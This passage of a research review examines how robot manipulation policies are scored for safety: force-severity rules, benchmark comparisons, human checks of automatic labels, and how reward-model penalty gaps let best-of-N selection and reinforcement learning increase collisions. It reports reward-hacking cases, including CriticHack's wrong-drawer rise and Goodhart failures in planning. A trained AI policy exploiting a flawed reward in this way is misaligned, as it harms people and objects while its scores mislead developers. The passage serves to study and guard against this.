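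A yes-or-no rule treats a contact of 201 N the same as one of 500 N, because both exceed 200 N. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure how far a rollout exceeds each limit. With F(t) for the force at time t:

```
margin   = smallest value of ( 200 − F(t) ) during the rollout

severity = 0                              if the margin is zero or more
           min( 1, −margin / (400 − 200) )  otherwise
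```

A peak of 201 N gives a margin of −1 and a severity of 0.005. A peak of 500 N gives a margin of −300 and the maximum severity of 1, the same severity as a peak of 400 N. The 400 N figure, which the paper describes as a heuristic, is based on a factor of two that ISO/TS 15066 uses for brief contact with people.

The other rules have their own severity scales, and a rollout gets the severity of its worst violation. Pushing an object 10 mm and striking with a force of 400 N both get a severity of 1, although the push may be trivial and the blow destructive. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that equal severity does not mean equal harm.

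### Success and safety rank policies differently

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365. On LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded more often than OpenVLA-7B (94.2% against 69.4%), but a smaller share of its rollouts, including failed ones, was free of violations (72.0% against 77.4%). On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first by success and sixth by safety.

The sixth place means little by itself, because the six safest policies were within 3 points of one another, a difference that could be chance with 900 rollouts each. The evidence is firmer for the five policies that shared the same starting conditions. Their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of rollouts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. For each of the five, slightly under half of the successful rollouts included a violation.

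*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used different rules and found a closer link between success and safety on LIBERO, where policies with higher success rates committed fewer violations per opportunity. It found no clear relationship on RoboCasa365, where it tested only five policies. How well success predicts safety therefore seems to depend on the tasks and the rules.

The share of unsafe successes also depends heavily on the force ceiling. Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with two other ceilings and left the remaining rules unchanged:

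| Force ceiling | LIBERO successes that broke a rule | RoboCasa-365 successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

They report that the order of the policies is fairly stable under moderate changes to the limits. The order is less stable when the force limit changes. Their average includes a change to the torque limit that had no effect on any result, and with the 500 N ceiling, none of the five sets of tasks kept the same policy as the sole leader on safety.

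The simulated forces are uncertain too. The simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out brief peaks, and Fan and colleagues warn that the size of a peak is partly an artefact of the software. A simulator can show that the arm hit the shelf, but a simulated force of 210 N might correspond to a force well above or below 200 N on a real robot.

### Checking automatic labels against people

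*SafeStage* compared its automatic safety labels with the judgments of people who watched 240 simulated rollouts without seeing those labels. The labels had an F1 score of 97.26%, a measure that falls both when the automatic check raises false alarms and when it misses violations. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic label: unsafe | 160 | 7 |
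| Automatic label: safe | 2 | 71 |

That is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.91. People can evidently recognise many safety violations from video alone, at least when given a specific requirement to check. Many of the scenarios also have obvious consequences, such as a bottle falling when the robot removes the can beneath it.

*SafeStage* warns that brief contacts and small violations of a required distance can be hard to see in the videos. In the seven cases that only the automatic check marked unsafe, the reviewers may have missed something, or the rule may have been too strict. The high F1 score is also weak evidence about force. The check counts a contact once it exceeds 0.1 N for several frames, and that threshold is 1/2,000 of the ceiling in *SafeVLA-Bench*, so the check mostly tests whether objects touched or moved.

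Huang and colleagues' contact rule forbids unintended contact that lasts more than 20 frames (one second), regardless of force. A reviewer checked 100 of the monitor's verdicts on human demonstrations, covering all of its rules, and confirmed all 100. When Huang and colleagues varied the permitted contact time, agreement with the reviewer stayed at 100% for limits up to 20 frames and fell to 75% for limits of 40 frames or more.

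This is good evidence that a two-second limit is too lenient, because that limit would excuse contacts the reviewer confirmed as violations. It is poor evidence that one second is short enough, though, because a stricter rule could lose agreement on only 19 of the 100 verdicts. The other 81 were already violations under the one-second rule, and a stricter rule would still flag them. The reviewer could also see the monitor's verdict and a timeline of the events behind it, which may have encouraged agreement.

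Huang and colleagues' one-second limit may miss the hardest blows. In the rollouts that broke one of Fan and colleagues' force limits, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted 50 milliseconds on LIBERO and up to 200 milliseconds on RoboCasa-365. If the contact ends as quickly as the peak in force, the one-second rule would miss a blow of any strength, but it would count an arm resting lightly against a cabinet for 1.1 seconds as a violation.

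A model that is given only eight frames, as Liang and colleagues' Robometer is by default, will usually miss such short events. In a ten-second rollout where the blow could come at any moment, the chance that one of those frames falls within a 50-millisecond blow is about 4%, and within a 200-millisecond blow about 16%. Even a frame that caught the blow would not show its force. Lasting effects are much easier to catch. When a robot on LIBERO pushed a bystander object out of place, the object typically stayed there for about two seconds of the recording or longer.

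### Do reward models fail because they lack touch?

Most reward models receive only images and text. If they under-penalise unsafe contact because they have no force or touch data, collecting more videos of bad robot behaviour would not help much.

A small test on a real robot supports part of this objection. Fan and colleagues tried their rules on a low-cost arm without suitable force sensors, so they dropped all the force and torque rules. One author instead used video to judge two other rules: whether the robot moved a bystander object, and whether its grip on the target was stable. A hard blow that moved nothing would not have counted as a violation. Four of the 26 successes broke a rule, all because the target slipped or fell early.

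People watching a robot do not feel the forces either, yet they still penalise collisions. In the lid video from Tian and colleagues, the bowl visibly topples, so a model would not need a force sensor to detect that something had gone wrong.

But this reply assumes that people and models had the same information, which was probably not true in the RoboArena comparison. RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves, so they may have heard a knock, noticed the table shake, looked from an angle the cameras did not cover, or picked up a cup afterwards and found a crack. These extra clues could explain some of the difference between their scores and the models'.

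Contact force and physical harm are unlikely to explain all of the gap between human penalties and reward model scores. The seven written reasons that Atreya and colleagues printed mention retries, sluggish motion and placement, all of which are visible on video. BOT-Scale provides better evidence because its raters saw only videos. Robometer's scores for successes were almost unrelated to their ratings, while a scorer that detects visible flaws matched the ratings much more closely. The videos therefore contained much of the information missing from Robometer's scores.

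A direct test would use the same real rollouts throughout. One group of people would rate each attempt live, and other randomly assigned groups would rate:

- the recording with sound
- the recording without sound
- only the frames that the reward model receives

If evaluators penalise a knock less when the sound is off, hearing the knock explains part of the gap. If they penalise it less only when they see just the few frames the model receives, the problem is how the model samples the video. If they still penalise the knock from those frames and the model does not, a lack of touch data cannot be the reason, because the evaluators had none either.

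The objection is much stronger for blows with no visible effect, but the reply fails there too. People watching a video cannot judge force well either, so both they and the model may miss the harm. Touch data would then improve the measurement of harm without necessarily narrowing the penalty gap. It could even widen the gap if a model given force data started to penalise blows that raters had overlooked.

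Force sensors also miss some contacts. A sensor in the robot's wrist may register the gripper hitting a vase, but not the vase then falling onto a glass. Fan and colleagues note that no sensor mounted on the robot can detect contact between two objects that the robot is not touching. Measuring how far a bystander object has moved also requires a camera or another external tracking system.

Contact data can be useful in training even if the finished model never receives it. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to calculate safety labels from abnormal contact, excessive actions and abrupt changes of state. They then trained a reward model to predict these labels, along with four others, from the instruction, the robot's planned actions and an AI-generated video of the expected result. The model predicted each label as low, medium or high, with an average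 F1 score between 0.73 and 0.76 depending on the label.

A model can thus learn something about safety from simulator data without force readings as input. But the result does not show that it can infer force from images, because the safety label also covers excessive actions, and the model receives the actions directly.

### Formal rules as a reference and a reward

*SafeVLA-Bench* and *SAFEMANIP* write their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. A program can then check every time step of a rollout against the same rules and report when a violation began.

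Such rules can also cover sequences that a rater might lose track of. One of Huang and colleagues' rules forbids the robot from touching clean items after handling raw food, unless it has been cleaned in between. No single frame shows the violation, since the second contact is a problem only because of the first.

However, the program needs exact object positions and contacts, which a simulator provides but a real robot has to estimate. The rules can also be wrong for a particular task. On a task that involved moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout by every policy broke one of Fan and colleagues' rules. The policies may all have made avoidable contact, or the task may require contact that the rules forbid, in which case a penalty would lower the score of a robot that did the task correctly.

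Rules also don't determine how large the penalty for a violation should be. Kong and colleagues cap the overall score at 0.339 out of 1 when the safety label is low, however well the robot did otherwise. Like the 200 N ceiling, the cap is a design choice and is not based on human ratings. A model trained to match such a score could follow the rule perfectly and still penalise contact much more or less than people do.

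Fan and colleagues used their rules to train the policy π0.5. They ran it 1,600 times on LIBERO tasks, paired safe successes with unsafe successes from the same starting state, and trained it on 607 such pairs to favour the safe versions. The share of new rollouts without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

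This preference could not have come from the success labels, because both rollouts in every pair succeeded. But almost all the violations consisted of moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, so the experiment provides little evidence about force. The same rules also produced both the training labels and the test results. The experiment did not test whether people would notice the improvement, or care about an object that moved 6 mm.

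The 607 pairs would be a good starting point for finding out. Each contains two successes from the same starting state, only one of which broke a rule, which is close to the matched comparison needed to measure the penalty gap. People and a reward model could score the videos of both rollouts, and the simulator's record would show how far the object moved and how hard the contact was. The pairs draw on only 170 unsafe rollouts, so they provide less independent evidence than 607 independent pairs would. Measuring the penalty for hard contact would also require new pairs with more violations of the force limits.

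## What the gap does when the score is used to choose or train

When a reward model's score is used to choose actions, select training data or train a policy, the highest-scored rollouts matter most. They can be unsafe even when the model's average agreement with people is high.

Suppose a policy produces 100 rollouts of one task, 10 of them harmful. People rank the harmful rollouts last, while a reward model ranks them first and agrees with people on every other pair. The model gets 900 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its preference-ordering accuracy is 82%, higher than any of the three models reached on RoboArena. But if the robot draws ten candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a harmful one whenever the ten include one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

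Two other invented models show how little we can learn from the accuracy. One ranks the clean rollouts correctly but scatters the harmful ones among them at random. The other correctly puts the harmful rollouts last but reverses 900 pairs of clean ones.

| | Harmful ranked first | Harm ignored | Harmful ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering accuracy | 82% | 91% | 82% |
| Harmful choice, 1 candidate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
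| Harmful choice, best of 5 | 41% | 10% | about 0% |
| Harmful choice, best of 10 | 65% | 10% | about 0% |
| Harmful choice, best of 30 | 96% | 10% | about 0% |

The most dangerous model and the safest one have the same accuracy. Most reward models are trained on progress labels, so real models are probably closer to ignoring harm than to preferring it. But ignoring harm can still raise the harm rate if harmful rollouts tend to succeed, for example because the quickest way to reach the shelf is to knock over the vase. If all 10 harmful rollouts were among 40 successes, a model that reliably picked a success and ignored harm would pick a harmful one 25% of the time.

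### Harm among the top-scored rollouts

A more useful measure is the harm rate among the k highest-scored rollouts, compared with the rate among all of them. In the example it is 100% for k = 10, against 10% overall. When the robot will choose among N candidates, researchers can estimate the harm rate of its choices from n rollouts they have already scored:

```
harm rate for best of N = Σ_{r=1..n} x_r · [ ((n − r + 1)/n)^N − ((n − r)/n)^N ]
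```

Here x_r is 1 if the rollout with the r-th highest score is harmful and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the probability that this rollout has the highest score among N random draws. The formula gives the same 65% for the example.

Neither measure distinguishes a rocking vase from a broken one. Weighting each ordering error by severity does:

```
weighted error = Σ w_ij · [1 if the model orders pair (i, j) wrongly, else 0] / Σ w_ij
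```

If w_ij is the difference between the two human scores, the weights come from human penalties. If the harmful and clean rollouts in the example differ by 40 points on average, and other pairs by 5, the weighted error is 64%, compared with 18% unweighted.

The penalty gap also affects individual choices between rollouts. In the earlier mug example, people took 40 points off for striking the vase and the model took off 2. If each model score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the model will score the rollout with the collision higher than the clean one 46% of the time. With the full 40-point penalty, it would do so only 3% of the time.

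*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour and recommends nine measures for such methods. One is a search for inputs that a method wrongly accepts, because random samples may contain few of them. None of the nine weights errors by the severity of harm.

### Choosing among candidate actions

Tian and colleagues argue that a reward model's calibration limits how much selection can improve a robot's behaviour, but they did not test this. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, ran a selection experiment in simulation. At each decision, the policy π0.5 generated N short action sequences. A scoring program, called the verifier, simulated each sequence for five control steps and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring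 sequence.

The researchers introduced errors into the verifier. In one condition, its simulated arm responded too strongly to commands. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, the share of attempts completed without a violation fell from 77% to 64% as N rose from 30 to 75, and the share with a violation rose from 13% to 20%. With an accurate verifier, the share completed without a violation stayed above 80%.

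This result is weak evidence that more candidates make a robot less safe. Each figure comes from about 90 attempts, so the 13-point drop has a 95% margin of roughly 13 points. The researchers also chose this group of tasks after seeing the results. Over all 60 cases and three kinds of verifier error, more candidates helped slightly:

| | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
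| Best of 75, inaccurate verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

There is firmer evidence that the verifier's errors removed most of the safety benefit. Choosing among 75 candidates lowered the violation rate by 5.8 points with an accurate verifier but by only 1.2 points with an inaccurate one.

Khattar and colleagues distinguish missed unsafe choices, where the verifier predicts no violation, from accepted ones, where it predicts the violation but gives the action enough credit for progress to outweigh it. Discarding every candidate with a predicted violation prevents accepted unsafe choices but not missed ones. When the verifier's object positions were noisy, missed unsafe choices under this rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

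Reward models can make both mistakes. One that samples eight frames may miss a knock, and one that recognises the knock may take off only 2 points. But unlike a learned reward model, the verifier in this experiment had an explicit safety score, and its errors came from predicting the wrong motion. A progress model can predict or observe the motion correctly and still give no penalty, because its training labels contain none. The experiment therefore shows how errors can undermine selection, but it does not estimate how much harm Robometer or GVL would cause.

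### Training a policy on the score

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced better policies. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict progress from 1 to 5 on three simulated tasks, saved it at several stages of training, and used each saved version as the reward model for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on held-out rollouts correlated at 0.83 with the policy's final performance.

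This supports using accuracy to choose a reward model for task success, at least on these tasks. It is not evidence about safety, because the labels measured progress and the final result measured success. The correlation might also be weaker among models that are all fairly accurate, because this comparison included the original VLM without fine-tuning.

To see how training could increase collisions, consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the original policy. In the ideal case, the share of each kind of rollout changes as follows:

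```
new share ∝ old share · exp( score / β )
```

A smaller β allows larger changes to the policy. Suppose β = 20 and a hypothetical policy mostly fails. The reward model gives 92 to a clean success and 90 to a success in which the robot strikes the vase, while people give them 95 and 55. For simplicity, the reward model and people both give every failure 30.

| | Before training | Trained on model scores | Trained on human scores |
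|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 20% | 62% | 83% |
| Success that strikes the vase | 10% | 28% | 6% |
| Failure | 70% | 10% | 11% |

Training on the model's scores nearly triples the number of collisions, even though the model scores clean successes slightly higher than those with collisions. The success rate is about 90% either way, so a developer who checked only success would not notice the extra collisions.

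*CriticHack* reports a real example of this pattern, with a different kind of error. Training a simulated robot on Robometer's scores raised its success rate at opening a particular drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on task completion.

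Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Again, easy comparisons with failures that made little progress kept the overall figure high, so it did little to reveal the problem. Wrong-drawer attempts had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so training made them more common.

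*CriticHack* turns this into a check before training, which labels the original policy's attempts and flags the reward if the unwanted kind scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Its predictions held in all nine training studies, though two were analysed only after training. For collisions during successful attempts, it would be more informative to compare successes that include a collision against clean successes. Comparing against all attempts would be too strict, because in the invented example it would flag even the human scores, since 55 is above the policy's average of 45.5.

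*ContactRL* (2025) shows the effect of leaving safety out of a hand-written reward for robots trained on tasks that involve touching people. When the reward covered only reaching the target, contact force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of rollouts. Adding a term for safe force cut this to 13% without changing the completion time, and further terms for jerky motion and proximity cut it to 0.2%. A larger safety weight made the robot overly cautious.

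### Choosing training data

Developers can also use a score to choose which recordings a policy should imitate. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this with RoboGrade's quality score, which deducts points for harm and retries. They started with 1,926 simulated rollouts, many with errors caused by deliberate disturbances. They trained policies on random rollouts, random successes or the rollouts with the highest quality scores, and tested each policy on 200 new scenes.

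| Training frames | Harm, random rollouts | Harm, random successes | Harm, highest quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 47.2% | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| 24,000 | 39.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| 47,000 | 30.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

In the smallest set, choosing data by quality instead of success cut the harm rate from 40.1% to 31.9%. It also raised the success rate from 91.4% to 95.9%, so the drop in harm did not come from the policy attempting less. A model whose scores reflected success but not harm would probably select data much like the random successes and miss most of this benefit.

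The three methods gave similar results in the largest set. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that variety matters more when there is more data. Alternatively, the harm rate of about 30% may reflect the limits of the policy itself. With selection by quality, that rate barely changed as the training set grew, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

The quality score in this experiment is unusually accurate because the researchers calculated both it and the final harm rates from the simulator's records. A reward model that scores video would miss some of the events in those records. The quality score also removes retries, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the deduction for harm.

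### Human penalties and recorded violations

The safety results from Khattar and colleagues, *ContactRL* and RoboGrade all concern recorded violations. A simulator or a force limit determined what counted as harm, and nobody rated how serious the resulting behaviour was. RoboGrade comes closest to human penalties because people's feedback helped set the size of its deductions, but its harm rate counts a light bump the same as a serious collision.

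*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used human judgments, but only of how well a robot performed its task. One author compared 300 pairs of simulated attempts to open a drawer, without knowing which had the higher true score. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted held-out ones with 97% accuracy. The researchers then used it to choose among 256 candidate plans at each step. When the robot followed the scores closely, it failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. The policy that supplied the starting point for the plans had succeeded in all 10 of its runs.

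The problem seems to lie in the 55 pairs that the author could not tell apart. With all 300 pairs in the correct order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With those 55 pairs removed, it never opened the drawer, although removing 55 random pairs did not cause the same failure. The plans a robot chooses among are often similar, so the order of close pairs matters. Two successful runs that differ only in a light knock could easily be a close pair.

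Testing a reward model on the candidates it will score is therefore more informative than testing it on a general collection. Another model in the study, trained on 500 simulated comparisons, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores had only a 0.07 correlation with the true quality of the candidate plans.

The choice of rater matters for this test too. Bakshi and Bose used 100 new comparisons of candidate plans to decide how closely the robot should follow the scores. When the person who had supplied the training labels made the comparisons, the robot followed the scores too closely and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. When the other author made them, it followed the scores much less closely and opened the drawer in all 10. Similarly, if the people who label the training data overlook brief knocks, asking them to check the model is unlikely to reveal the missing penalty.
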